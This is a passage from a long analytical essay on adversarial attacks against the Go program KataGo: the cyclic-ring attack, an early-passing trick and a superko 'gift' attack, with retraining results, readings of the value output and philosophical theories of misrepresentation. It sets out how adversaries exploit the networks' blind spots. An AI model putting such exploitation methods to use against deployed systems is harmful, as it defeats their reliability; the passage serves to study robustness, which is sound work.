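The transformer still misjudges rings. The original adversary had never trained against a transformer, but it won 2.5 percent of its games against this one at 512 visits. After 409 more days of computing, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Counting the original adversary's training, the attack used more than four times as much computing as training the transformer did. The weakness is not specific to transformers, because the same adversary also did well against a small convolutional network that the team had trained for comparison.

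The team tracked both networks through training and found that the weakness appeared early and persisted. The networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger, so ordinary self-play seems to produce the error. At equal strength, the transformer was perhaps slightly less vulnerable than the convolutional network, so convolution explains at most a small part of the weakness.

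The transformer still lost on 13 by 13 boards, and the team built a ring on an 11 by 11 board that it misjudged even with 512 visits. These results count against the objection that its 16 layers may be too few to follow a long ring. Smaller boards have smaller rings, so a network that only lacked depth should do better on them. The team doesn't rule out that a much deeper transformer could handle these rings.

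The result rules out convolution as the general cause of the error, but it leaves more of the liberty-counting idea standing than one might think. The toy model overcounts because its totals keep no record of the stones they already cover, and a network can make that mistake over long distances too. Suppose that each layer doubles the stretch of the group that a stone knows about. Let $T_k(s)$ be the number of liberties on the $2^k$ stones that begin at stone $s$ and run clockwise. The next layer then combines two stretches:

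$$T_{k+1}(s) = T_k(s) + T_k(s+2^k)$$

In a ring of 16 stones with six liberties, each touching one stone, the fourth layer gives the correct answer, 6. The fifth gives 12 and the sixth 24, because the stretches being counted overlap. For a line of 16 stones, counted from its end, the answer stays at 6 in later layers because there is nothing past the other end to add. So a network with no convolution could still overcount the liberties of rings while counting those of ordinary groups correctly. Nobody has checked whether the team's transformer does anything like this.

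The experiment is also an incomplete test of architecture, because the transformer never trained on ring positions. The experiment shows that changing the architecture alone doesn't remove the error, but a transformer might still need fewer examples than a convolutional network to learn rings properly.

### Mixing the two designs

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes networks that mix convolutional and transformer blocks. The best arrangement on small boards repeated a pattern of two convolutional blocks and one transformer block. For the full-size board, the study compared a ten-block network of this kind with a fully convolutional ten-block network. Both were trained on a million online games between strong human amateurs, not by self-play.

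| Test | Convolutional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Attack probability over 24 of the adversary's games | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Accuracy in reading ladders | 59.15% | 80.01% |
| Wins against four older KataGo networks | 53.6% | 60.9% |

The hybrid's error on rings is much smaller than the convolutional network's, but still large. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, a network that rated every position as even would have a mean squared error of exactly 1. The convolutional network's error was far higher, so it must often have predicted the wrong winner with high confidence. The hybrid's error was about 1. It may rate all of these rings as close to even, or it may be right about some and badly wrong about others.

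The ladder result helps to separate the effect of architecture from that of experience. Ladders are common, so the convolutional network can't have lacked examples, but it still read them poorly, and transformer blocks helped. Following a pattern across the whole board therefore seems to be harder for convolution. Rings pose the same difficulty and are also rare.

These ring tests used games that the adversary had already played against KataGo. KataGo's own retrained networks also did well against fixed attacks, but they lost once an adversary could adapt to them. The hybrid's results are therefore weak evidence of how it would do against an adversary that could adapt to it.

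### Why the lessons don't carry over

After the transformer result, the team suspected that training was to blame. *Beyond the Board* mentions self-play as a possible cause, since a program that plays only itself may develop habits that its opponent never challenges. The hybrid study wasn't designed to test this idea, but it provides evidence against it. Its convolutional network never played itself. It learned from games by people who would have had little trouble with a ring, yet it misjudged rings badly. Large rings hardly ever occur in either human games or self-play, so self-play probably matters mostly because it is one way to train a program without exposing it to rings in danger. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one small network and 24 games.

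Rarity in training probably does cause errors of this general sort. In *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers*, the network still had trouble with rare patterns after 2.5 million training games made for life-and-death problems. But KataGo's errors can't be due simply to too few ring games. The nine rounds of retraining raised the share of games against a ring-building adversary to 18 percent, more than 200 times the share in KataGo's first training on such games, and the last adversary still won 42 percent of its games at 65,536 visits. Those games lacked variety because each round's opponent specialised in one style of ring.

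Wu replied to the study that it means little that the adversary settled on one particular ring, because it has no reason to look further once it finds something that works. He thinks there are a huge number of tactically different ring fights, and that any adversary will stumble on one or two that the network still gets wrong. He says the fights can differ in the ring's size, its eyes and the groups around it, and can also involve loose connections, kos, liberties that need a preparatory move, and rings inside rings.

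As a rough count, three values each for the ring's size, the size of its eye, the state of the inner group and the kind of race, combined with five yes-or-no features (a two-headed dragon, loose connections, kos, preparatory moves and a ring within the ring), give $3^4 \times 2^5 = 2592$ kinds of cyclic position. If three groups can each have between one and ten liberties, there are about 2.6 million. Many of these combinations can't occur, and many of the rest need the same move, but there are still too many to write them all down as starting positions.

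I don't think this count explains the failure by itself, and Wu doesn't claim that it does.

Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, and Wu notes that some remain hard for professionals even after a lifetime of study. KataGo handles most of these races because they come up often in self-play, but by Wu's account too little of what it learns from them carries over to rings. For a person, most of it does carry over, since a ring's liberties and eyes follow the same rules as any other group's. A learner whose concept of a liberty applied to groups of every shape would not need 2592 separate lessons. KataGo may therefore not need a concept of a ring, only a way of counting liberties that also works on rings.

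Some of what the network learned does carry over to new attacks, however. The two extra adversaries barely won at 4096 visits, and in rounds five, six and eight the adversaries never got past opponents with 64 visits. If the network had only memorized each ring separately, new attacks should have stayed as easy to find as the first one. The results fit a network that has learned several partial rules, each covering a group of similar rings, with gaps between the groups. The team describes the finding in much the same way, and makes the stronger claim that Go programs fail to represent the ring as a feature.

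Retraining has also only partly corrected errors that don't involve cyclic groups. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu describes training a KataGo network for several months on the 9 by 9 board alone, including many positions that it had misjudged. The network improved a lot, but its evaluations of many lines were still questionable.

The team suggests remedies that nobody has yet shown to work on cyclic groups. One is to find ways to generate varied attacks with less computing, because producing adversaries took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Others are to train against a population of opponents and to let the network keep learning while an attacker learns to exploit it.

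### The weakness in 2026

The May 2024 network is the latest KataGo network with published results against an adversary trained to beat it. KataGo's training site released its first network of a larger, 28-block design that same month, but the team that tested the May 2024 network left the larger design out because adapting their software would have taken extra work. A much larger 40-block network, trained by outside contributors, joined the self-play run in April 2026, and transformer networks followed in August. The site's announcements up to April don't mention rings. AI Sensei, which sells game analysis, promises fewer misreadings in complicated fights in its notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, but the notice gives no figures and doesn't mention rings either.

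KataGo's developer, Wu, commented most recently in a Go Magic interview published in March 2026. He says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still calls the problem unsolved, and expects that some large enough ring with the right combination of features will fool the network. He gives no win rates, so it is unclear whether a 2026 network would be harder to attack than the one from May 2024.

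If KataGo still starts some of its games from ring positions, its new transformer networks are learning from rings on a much larger scale than the team's own transformer did in the 2024 experiment. Resuming an existing adversary's training against one of the new networks would show whether combining a transformer with large-scale ring training works better than either change alone.

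## Which claim about the game KataGo gets wrong

KataGo's newer networks evaluate many ring positions differently from the 2022 network, and Wu regards the newer evaluations as correct. The older evaluations can be incorrect only if they amount to a claim about the game. A value output of 0.99 is only a number, and people usually put it into words as "KataGo is 99 percent sure of winning", which doesn't specify the opponent or how well both sides would play.

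### Three readings of the value output

At least three claims fit a high value output:

- The position is won for KataGo if both sides play perfectly from here (the best-play reading).
- KataGo would win from here if a copy of KataGo took over the other side (the self-play reading).
- KataGo will beat the opponent it is now facing (the opponent reading).

Perfect play leads to a fixed result, and a komi that includes half a point rules out ties, so every position is either won or lost. On the best-play reading, 0.99 therefore means near-certainty that the position is won. On the other two readings, it is a forecast of how often KataGo would win, and any number between 0 and 1 could be exactly right.

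The hand-made position separates the first two readings. Black can always win it, but KataGo loses it as Black to a copy of itself 40 percent of the time. A value output of 0.6 for Black would forecast that self-play perfectly, but it would be much too low as a degree of confidence that Black can force a win.

Pelrine's nine-stone game distinguishes the opponent reading from the other two. With that head start, the bot would have won with best play and would almost certainly have beaten a copy of itself, so an estimate of 99 percent would have been fair on both of those readings. On the opponent reading, the same estimate would have been wrong from the start of the game, because Pelrine knew the ring attack and won.

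| Position | Is 99 percent right with best play? | Against a copy of KataGo? | Against the actual opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the nine-stone game | yes | almost certainly | no |
| Annotated game, move 74, ring easy to save | yes | probably | no |
| Annotated game, after move 189, ring lost | no | unknown | no |

The opponent reading fits KataGo poorly. Apart from the last five moves, nothing in the network's input depends on who the opponent is, and the 2022 network had trained only on games against itself. For the same position and recent moves, it gives the same number whether the opponent is a beginner or the adversary. The adversary's network trained only on games against KataGo, so its value output is naturally read as a forecast of beating KataGo. In 250 games against the raw network, the team's first adversary predicted near the end that it would win 98.6 percent of the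 time, and it won 98.8 percent.

The self-play reading matches what the value output learned to predict, but the best-play reading fits how most people use KataGo, since a player who asks it to analyse a game between two humans wants to know who was ahead.

### The ownership output and the ring's safety

The ownership output can be read in the same three ways. A high value at a point in the ring could mean that KataGo would own that point at the end of a perfectly played game, a game against a copy of itself, or the current game. The self-play reading again matches the training target.

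Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, interpret the ownership output as the predicted probability of "eventual territorial control". They use it to measure how strongly fights in different parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. KataGo played in none of those games, so they need the output to describe the position rather than KataGo's habits. They also checked KataGo's numbers against Leela Zero's to make sure they reflect the game and not one program. This check is sensible for most positions, but it would show little for a ring, because Leela Zero misjudges rings too.

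Even on the best-play reading, ownership differs from whether a group is alive. A player may do best to give up a living group for something bigger, and the opponent then holds those points at the end. Whether the ring is safe is also separate from who wins. Pelrine captured the bot's ring in one game on KGS but still lost. An output showing the ring as safe late in that game would have been wrong, while an output predicting a win for the bot would have been right on all three readings.

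In the annotated game, the high value and ownership outputs were correct on the best-play reading until a single mistake by KataGo at move 189 made them incorrect. The policy output chose that move, or at least failed to suggest a better one. But the policy was trained to predict the move that search prefers, and in such positions, search with about as many visits as in training preferred a losing move, so the policy's prediction may have been correct.

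### The case that KataGo made no error

One can defend the value output in a similar way. It was trained to predict who would win when KataGo plays both sides. If a copy of KataGo took over from the adversary just after the mistake, it would also rate the ring as safe, and its policy output would give a low probability to the moves needed to attack it. It would play elsewhere, the ring would survive, and KataGo would win by a large margin, as its 99 percent prediction implied. On this view, the adversary's win doesn't show that the prediction was wrong, because the prediction was only about games KataGo plays against itself.

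This is the strongest case against calling the output an error, and neither the lost games nor the judgment of a strong human player can refute it. But it holds only if the copy almost always fails to capture the ring. If the copy captured the ring in 10 percent of games, and the ring decided each game, the correct forecast would be 90 percent. An output of 99 percent would understate the risk of losing by a factor of ten.

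KataGo's own search gives some reason to doubt that the copy would fail so reliably. The search uses the same network to choose moves for both sides, so it resembles small-scale self-play. In most of the test positions, a search of 500,000 visits found the saving move and also worked out how White would punish the wrong one. A copy playing White with that many visits would probably capture those rings. The self-play reading therefore depends on the number of visits. In the later part of the 2022 network's training, KataGo used only 1,500 visits on some turns of its self-play games and 250 on the others.

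Even at those numbers, White would have many chances to capture the ring. KataGo doesn't resign in self-play, so the game would continue until few points were left to contest, and White could then fill the ring's outside liberties while losing almost no points. Since KataGo's evaluation usually collapses just before the capture, a copy one move from taking the ring would probably detect the capture. This suggests that the true forecast was below 99 percent, but not by how much.

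### What the retraining shows about self-play

KataGo's own training run later provided something close to a test, because from December 2022 it started some self-play games from ring positions. Let $v$ be the value output for such a position and $q$ the fraction of self-play games that KataGo's side wins from it. If training could adjust the output for this position alone, the average adjustment would follow

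$$\text{change in } \log\frac{v}{1-v} \;\propto\; q - v$$

If copies of KataGo had let the ring live 99 times in 100, $q$ and $v$ would have been equal, and training on these games would not have changed the network's estimate.

The original adversary won every game against the raw 2022 network, but Wang and colleagues report that it won only 118 of 2,000 against the raw May 2023 network. These results come from the policy output, so they don't measure the value output directly. But the policy learns from the search, and the search would have been unlikely to start saving rings if the value output had kept rating them as safe. So in a good share of the ring positions, self-play results probably differed from what the old network predicted.

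That inference doesn't extend to the 2022 network itself. As training went on, newer networks played the games, so a small early improvement in one network could lead to more captures in the next network's games. The results might have started close to the old predictions and moved away from them only as KataGo learned.

Self-play also differs from match play because Wu mixes random noise into the policy output on turns with a full search. The noise has a weight of 25 percent, so the search sometimes examines moves it would otherwise neglect. If White's trapping move has a policy probability of 0.1 percent and the noise happens to put 20 percent on it, the search treats its probability as about 5 percent and tries it within a few dozen playouts. Without noise, it might need tens of thousands. A copy in self-play could therefore capture rings that it would miss in an ordinary match.

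The starting positions may have given more direct help. Wang and colleagues quote Wu's announcement that he had uploaded "sgfposes and hintposes" and spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, varying the number of liberties or apparently false eyes that the same group had. If a "hintpose" includes a suggested move, as the name suggests, some of the games show how KataGo plays after a hint.

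The formula above also omits the effect of sharing the network's weights across all positions. Results from a ring with four liberties change the evaluation of a similar ring with five. KataGo's estimate for a particular lost ring could therefore have fallen even if its copies would never have captured that ring.

The nine rounds of adversarial training can't settle the matter either, because the value output also learned from the network's games against the adversary. Games against an opponent that always goes for the ring don't show what a copy of KataGo would do, so after this training the self-play reading no longer describes what the output learned to predict.

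### The direct test

A researcher could settle this by having the 2022 network play itself from its lost positions. The sixteen positions from the search experiment, with KataGo's losing move added, would be a good start. Two copies would play a hundred games from each position, using the same visits and noise as in the original training, and the researcher would compare the results with the network's value output for that position. If the output was 99 percent and KataGo's side lost about one game in a hundred, the prediction was true on the self-play reading. If it lost ten or more, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

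Having copies of KataGo play each other from the matched pairs of boards, with intact and broken rings, would be a sharper test. If the copies get similar results from both versions of a dead ring, at least one of the network's two very different ratings is a false forecast of self-play. If they capture the broken ring but not the intact one, both ratings could be true, which would be the best support so far for the defence of KataGo. This test doesn't rely on Pelrine's judgment of a position, and repeating it at 100,000 visits would show how much the result depends on search.

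No published study up to October 2026 appears to report either version. The closest result is the 40 percent loss rate on the hand-made board, which has no ring. It shows that KataGo's results against itself can differ greatly from the result of best play, so the defence is more than a quibble.

That argument doesn't cover one other network, the small convolutional one that learned from strong amateurs' games. It also misjudged rings, although such players would usually capture a dead one. If its value output forecasts how such players' games end, then it is wrong to predict a near-certain win for the owner of a dead ring. The network is much weaker than KataGo, but its case shows that the error can occur even when the players who produced the training target don't share it.

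### The passing trick

The first adversary, trained for 20 V100 GPU-days, won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It raises a different question about how to interpret KataGo's output. In 250 games that Wang and colleagues examined, the raw network passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86.3.

The adversary wins because of how the game is scored. It takes a corner and scatters stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo is far stronger. Two humans would agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules used in these games, stones still on the board when both players pass generally count as they stand. An area that contains enemy stones then counts for neither player, and the adversary's corner is enough to win.

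Before it passes, KataGo is winning on the best-play reading, because it has time to capture the scattered stones. It would also beat a copy of itself from there. After the pass, the opponent can end the game and win by passing too. Even a short search finds this reply, so a copy playing with the visits used in training would almost certainly find it. Under the rules in force, KataGo's output after the pass is therefore false on all three readings.

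Some people have argued that KataGo passed because, like a human player, it treated the game as already won. If its output meant that it was ahead once the dead stones were removed, the output was correct. Wang and colleagues reject this explanation because they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, the rules matched ones that KataGo had trained on, and the network receives the rules as input. Every rule set that KataGo supports scores the board automatically, so it never trained on games in which players agree about dead stones.

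The habit may come from its training, though. Its self-play rules remove dead stones from areas that are safe whatever the opponent does, and the network may have learned to leave such stones alone without learning exactly where this is safe. The researchers could check how much the network relies on the scoring rules by changing only that input and measuring any change in the predicted margin.

The patch that stopped the trick caused a simpler kind of loss, which can happen even if nothing in the network is false. The patch usually forbids KataGo to pass, which hurts it in a seki, a standoff where whoever plays first loses stones. In one such position, the unpatched program passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched program has to play and loses by 25.5.

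### The gift attack

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes another way to beat KataGo without a ring. An adversary trained with 6 percent as much computing as its target, KataGo's December 2023 network, won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 visits per move. The study puts the threshold of superhuman play at 64 visits. The adversary won far less often when KataGo searched much more.

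The attack depends on the rule against repeating a position. KataGo adds a second stone to a lone one, and the adversary captures both with a single move. Normally KataGo could then capture the stone that took them. But that would return the board to its position before KataGo added its stone, and the version of the rule in force, positional superko, forbids any repetition of the board. Because KataGo can't recapture, a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life, and KataGo loses the game. Another version of the rule forbids a repetition only if the same player is to move. It would allow the recapture, because KataGo was to move the first time and the adversary would be to move the second time.

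Wu found that the raw network's outputs in these positions did not vary when he changed the repetition rule. That is strong evidence of error, because the rule decides who wins, and the same output can't be right both when KataGo recaptures and when it can't. The self-play defence doesn't help much, either. A copy of KataGo can exploit the mistake without a plan, just by taking two stones that KataGo has offered. The program that enforces the rules then prevents the recapture, whether or not any network has accounted for the repetition rule.

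The information was available to the network, since its input includes the rule in force and marks moves that repetition currently makes illegal. Wu's best guess is that the network generalized too far. Which version of the repetition rule applies makes no difference in more than 99.9 percent of positions, and similar shapes in which the gift is harmless come up fairly often in ordinary games. Older networks misjudged the same positions. After Wu added some of them to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

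The ring attack resembles the gift attack more than the passing trick. No scoring convention makes a dead ring safe, since every rule set removes captured stones from the board. As in the gift attack, the deciding fact is available from the input, here from the layout of the stones, but the network's evaluation doesn't reflect it. In the matched pairs, the evaluation also responds to whether the ring is closed, which is irrelevant. The gift attack shows no similar error.

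Using Wu's contrasting examples, a researcher could show the 2022 network the same ring with ten liberties, then seven, then four, and see whether its value output falls when the ring becomes impossible to save. If the output stayed near 99 percent throughout, the network would be as insensitive to the ring's liberties as the later network was to the repetition rule. The self-play defence would still be stronger for the ring than for the gift, because capturing a ring requires White to find a plan, often several moves long, in a place that its own network rates as not worth attacking.

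## Theories that fix content by causes or by training history

Even if the 2022 network's evaluation turned out not to depend on how close a ring is to capture, that would not settle whether any state inside the network is false, because a state unaffected by the danger may never have been about safety. Some philosophers think a state gets its content from what causes it, and others think it gets its content from what evolution, learning or training shaped it to do.

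### One signal and four meanings

This section compares the theories by assuming that the 2022 network computes one signal for each group on the board, and that later layers use it to judge the position. The signal is high for ordinary living groups, low for ordinary dead ones, and high for a ring that is already dead. Nobody has found such a signal, though channels M4 and K15 are candidates. At least four meanings would fit its behaviour.

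| What a high signal might mean | Ordinary living group | Dead ring |
|---|---|---|
| The group is alive | true | false |
| The group is alive or is a ring | true | true |
| The running total of liberties along the group is high | true | true |
| The group looks like groups that survived in self-play | true | true |

The running total comes from Wu's unconfirmed hypothesis, on which the network counts a ring's liberties again on every lap.

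The signal misrepresents the dead ring only if it means "alive". On the other readings it is true, and the error is in later layers that respond to a high signal as if the group needed no defence.

### What the signal indicates

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) starts from natural signs, such as smoke, which carries information about fire. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply the main theories of representation to language models, and they give Dretske's definition. Under suitable background conditions, a state $r$ carries the information that $p$ when

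$$P(p \mid r) = 1$$

If 60,000 of 100,000 groups are alive and 10 are dead rings, and the signal is high for all of these and low for the rest, then a group with a high signal has a probability of 60,000/60,010, or about 0.9998, of being alive. Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1, so a high signal does not carry the information that the group is alive, but it does carry the information that the group is alive or is a ring.

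Some philosophers require only that the state make $p$ more probable. The signal then does carry information about life, but it carries at least as much about "alive or a ring". The information that a signal $S$ shares with a fact $X$ is

$$I(S;X) = H(S) - H(S \mid X)$$

where $H(S)$ measures the uncertainty about the signal and $H(S \mid X)$ the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $X$. A person who knows whether each group is "alive or a ring" can predict the signal exactly, so no uncertainty remains. A person who knows only whether each group is alive will now and then meet a dead ring with a high signal. The reading on which the signal is never wrong therefore gets the highest score.

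Baker and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image. This person reaches to the wrong side, yet their visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. The problem also affects research on neural networks. A speaker in the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* complains that most work on the internals of networks doesn't deal with misrepresentation. A researcher who names a channel after whatever activates it will never find that channel in error.

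Dretske wanted a theory that allowed for error, so he tied content to a learning period. A state represents $p$ if it carried the information that $p$ at the end of that period, whatever causes it later. KataGo's learning period would be its training. If training had contained no dead rings, a high signal would always have occurred with a living group, and a high signal caused by a dead ring in a later game would be false.

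Fodor objected that such a record fits the disjunction "alive or a ring" equally well, because the signal would also have been high for a dead ring had one turned up in training. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, a thesis on Fodor and Dretske, agrees that the appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible. The end of training is also harder to identify for KataGo than for a child learning the word "dog". A teacher can decide that the child's lessons are over, but KataGo's training continued after the 2022 network, which was only one of many versions its developers saved.

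### Functions and the bacterium's magnet

Dretske later relied on function instead. The philosopher Feser (2010) illustrates the theory on his blog with a doorbell. When a faulty doorbell rings by itself, people still take the ringing to mean that someone has pushed the button, because that is what the doorbell is there to announce. People gave the doorbell this function, just as Wu gave KataGo's ownership output the function of predicting who will hold each point. But nobody designed the assumed signal, so its function has to come from somewhere else.

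Dretske looked for natural functions in biological need. His example was a marine bacterium containing tiny magnets that align it with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field leads it downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. If someone holds a bar magnet over the water, the bacterium swims up and dies. One can say that its magnets misrepresented where the safe water was, or that they correctly indicated the direction of a magnetic field that was misleading on this occasion. The bacterium's need for safe water doesn't settle which description is right.

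In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske answered that the ambiguity disappears in more flexible systems. If an animal can detect a danger by several cues and learn new ones, the cues that trigger its internal state can change over time while the danger stays the same, so the state is about the danger.

KataGo may be flexible in this way. A group can be safe because it has many liberties or because it has two eyes. If the signal is high in both cases, it can't just mean that the running total of liberties is high. Ring training presumably changed the cues again, but the signal, if it survived, still varied with whether groups lived. Dretske's answer would then favour "alive" as the signal's content, which would make the 2022 signal false about dead rings.

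The weak point is that natural indication in Dretske's sense has to be exact, and the link with life was never exact, before or after ring training. Slater's objection also applies to this step. In *Indication and adaptation* (1992), Godfrey-Smith examines the later version of the theory in Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He concludes that correlation and function don't combine to produce representation, though he thinks parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

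### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, first published in *Psychosemantics* (1987), doesn't rely on functions or history. Goldstein and Levinstein explain it with the concept of a zebra. Zebras cause people to think "zebra", and so do painted mules. But the mules have this effect only because zebras do, whereas zebras would have it even if mules fooled no one. Because the dependence runs in only one direction, the concept is about zebras, and a person who applies it to a painted mule is wrong.

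For the signal to mean "alive", two things must hold:

- If living groups no longer raised the signal, dead rings would no longer raise it either.
- If dead rings no longer raised the signal, living groups would still raise it.

Training KataGo on ring positions comes close to showing that living groups can keep their effect on the network when dead rings lose theirs. After this training, the raw May 2023 network lost few games to the original adversary and still played ordinary positions well.

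It is less certain that the effect of dead rings on the signal depends on the effect of living groups. If someone cut the connections that pass totals from stone to stone, neither kind of group would raise the signal. In the toy model of liberty counting, a line with six liberties has a total of 6, and a ring with six liberties reaches 48. Suppose that a total of 5 is now enough for a high signal. But if that threshold rose to 20, only the ring would reach it, so the ring's effect does not always depend on the living group's. Fodor's theory goes by what would happen in the circumstances most like the actual ones, and it isn't obvious that cutting connections is a smaller change than raising the threshold.

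Fodor's test may also select the wrong content. In the toy model, living groups and dead rings both raise the signal by having a high total. If living groups no longer had high totals, they would stop raising the signal, but high totals would still raise it. If high totals stopped raising the signal, living groups would stop raising it too. By Fodor's test, the signal is therefore about the total and is correct about the dead ring. This conclusion fails if the signal also responds to eyes, because living groups can then raise it in ways other than having a high total.

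### The frog and the small dark thing

A frog catches flies by snapping at small, dark, moving things, so it will also snap at a pellet thrown past it. The frog misrepresents the pellet if the brain state that triggers the snap means "fly" or "food", but if that state means "small dark moving thing", the frog represents the pellet correctly and is only unlucky that it is inedible.

| The frog | KataGo |
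|---|---|
| A fly | A living group |
| A small dark moving thing | A group with a high running total |
| A pellet | A dead ring |
| A pond where such things are nearly always flies | Self-play, where such groups nearly always live |
| Snapping | Playing elsewhere |

Many philosophers hope to settle the frog's case by asking what natural selection favoured. Their theories, called teleosemantic, tie content to functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters usually take an item's function to be whatever natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood is why hearts spread. A heart that fails to pump still has that function, so functions look like a good basis for explaining error.

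Fodor replied that selection doesn't settle which of the two contents the frog's state has either. Frogs that snapped at flies had more offspring, but the same frogs also snapped at small dark things, since flies are small and dark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the rival hypothesis that selection favoured eyes that locate black dots, because snapping at black dots gets the frog flies. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, this indeterminacy has played a leading part in persuading philosophers that the whole attempt to explain content in natural terms might fail.

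Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, raise the same difficulty for neural networks. People say that an image classifier misclassifies a stop sign with a few bits of tape on it, but this is an error only if the classifier was a stop-sign detector. It may instead have learned to detect some complicated property shared by nearly all the stop signs in its training data, in which case its response to the tape shows what it was detecting all along. On this view, the adversary's games against KataGo are experiments that reveal the property behind the signal, and that property is not life.

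### What the signal's users need

Ruth Millikan avoids the frog problem by looking at the parts of the system that use a state, which she calls its consumers. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains how she distinguishes them from the producer, the mechanism that makes the state. A state's content is the condition that had to hold for its consumers to do their job in the way that historically explains why they exist. The frog's tongue and stomach did their job because the dark thing was food, not because it was dark, so the state means something like "food here" and is false of the pellet. Similarly, DeLancey concludes in his lecture notes, *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, that the bacterium's magnets direct it away from oxygen and not towards north, because it has no use for north.

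The later layers, and through them the search, consume KataGo's signal. When the signal is high, the program tends to play elsewhere, which worked in the past because the group survived without help. By Millikan's condition, a high signal means that the group is safe to leave, so it is false when the group is a dead ring.

A dead ring in a new game may look unlike anything in KataGo's history, which raises the question of how the signal could have a function there. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) allows an item to take its function from the device that produces it. Such devices sometimes work in abnormal conditions, so their products can fail to do what they are for. Here the device is the part of the network that computes the signal, and a dead ring is an abnormal condition for it.

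The best objection is that the relevant consumer is the later layers, which training adjusted to predict how self-play games end. For those predictions to be accurate, the signal had to occur when the group would still be on the board at the end of a game KataGo played against itself. If copies of KataGo usually fail to capture dead rings, a dead ring met that condition, just as a pellet would have met a frog's needs if pellets had been nutritious in the pond where frogs evolved. The signal would then mean "survives in self-play", and whether it was false would depend on games that nobody has run.

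The search needs something closer to life under best play, because Wu wrote it to look for moves that hold up against strong replies. But the search is fixed code that training didn't shape, so its function comes from Wu's intentions, like the doorbell's. Cappelen and Dever list three possible sources of an AI system's function: its designers' purposes, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the combination of the system with its users. For KataGo, the designer's purpose and its use for analysing games both favour "alive". If survival for a set of weights means avoiding changes in training, then the survival source favours "survives in self-play".

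### What the mechanism responds to

Karen Neander holds that a state's content depends on the system that produces it, rather than on the systems that use it. A review of her work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares the two approaches using the frog. The frog's visual state means "this is food" if its users fix the content, and "this is a small dark moving thing" if its producer does, because the visual system has the function of responding to those features. Neander's own main example is the toad. *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of her 2017 book, reports one of her principles, that a perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents. The toad's visual system is sensitive to size, movement and contrast, but it cannot sense nutrition.

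If the network computes the signal from a running total, Neander's theory seems to make the signal about that total. The signal is then true of the dead ring, and KataGo's visual system, so to speak, worked correctly, but KataGo responded badly. The theory fits cases in which a network has correct information and misuses it. Its drawback is that the signal can be false only when the mechanism breaks down, and nothing broke down in the games against the adversary.

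One can resist this within Neander's theory, on which a mechanism's function is to respond to what it was useful to respond to in the past, not to everything that affects it now. For a group without a loop, the running total equals the number of liberties. Since nearly all the large groups in training lacked loops, one could say that the mechanism's function is to respond to liberties. The signal would then mean "this group has many liberties", which is false of a dead ring with only six. The frog problem therefore recurs for this mechanism, as a choice between liberties and running totals. The matched pairs of boards can't settle that choice, because they show that closing the ring changes what the network does now, whereas function depends on what it did in training.

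Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, objects more generally to Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. She thinks a state could misrepresent in the same way every time, as every experience of colour would if nothing in the world were coloured. Theories that tie content to what a state tracks have trouble allowing this. KataGo's signal is reliably wrong about dead rings but usually right about other groups, so these theories can derive the content "alive" from the correct cases. Mendelovici's problem would arise if the network had a separate signal that was high only for dead rings. That signal would have no correct uses from which to derive the content "alive", so a tracking theory would tend to count it as a correct detector of dead rings.

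### Whether training can stand in for evolution

Teleosemantic theories apply to KataGo only if training can give its states functions. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that it can. Training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals reproduce. They acknowledge that mutations are random whereas training changes weights in the direction that lowers the loss, but see no reason why this should matter. Both processes have something that counts as a goal, and normal and abnormal ways of reaching it.

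Selection also involves a population in which some variants outlast others. Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, works on one network and calculates which small changes would reduce its errors, without building other variants. This difference also seems harmless, because a function requires that an item's past effects explain why it is there, and in gradient descent those effects determine each adjustment.

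Training leaves a clearer record than evolution does. Suppose that the signal directly sets the network's probability that a group will survive. As with the value output, training then moves the signal towards what happened. This adjustment depends on the group's fate, not on the running total. If a group has a high total but its owner loses it, training pushes the signal down. In the frog's pond, flies and small dark things had the same effect on survival because they were the same things, whereas KataGo's designers wrote down what counts as success in training. That is a reason to take the group's survival, rather than the running total, as the content of any output with its own target.

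The reason is weaker for a signal deep inside the network, which has no target of its own. Training adjusts it in whatever way helps the later layers. Cappelen and Dever illustrate the difficulty with a financial adviser whom a bank asks to find good loans. If he says he looks for loans that will benefit the bank, he has explained why he uses his method, but not which feature of an application he looks for. Similarly, the signal may be about the running total even if training kept it because it helped predict survival.

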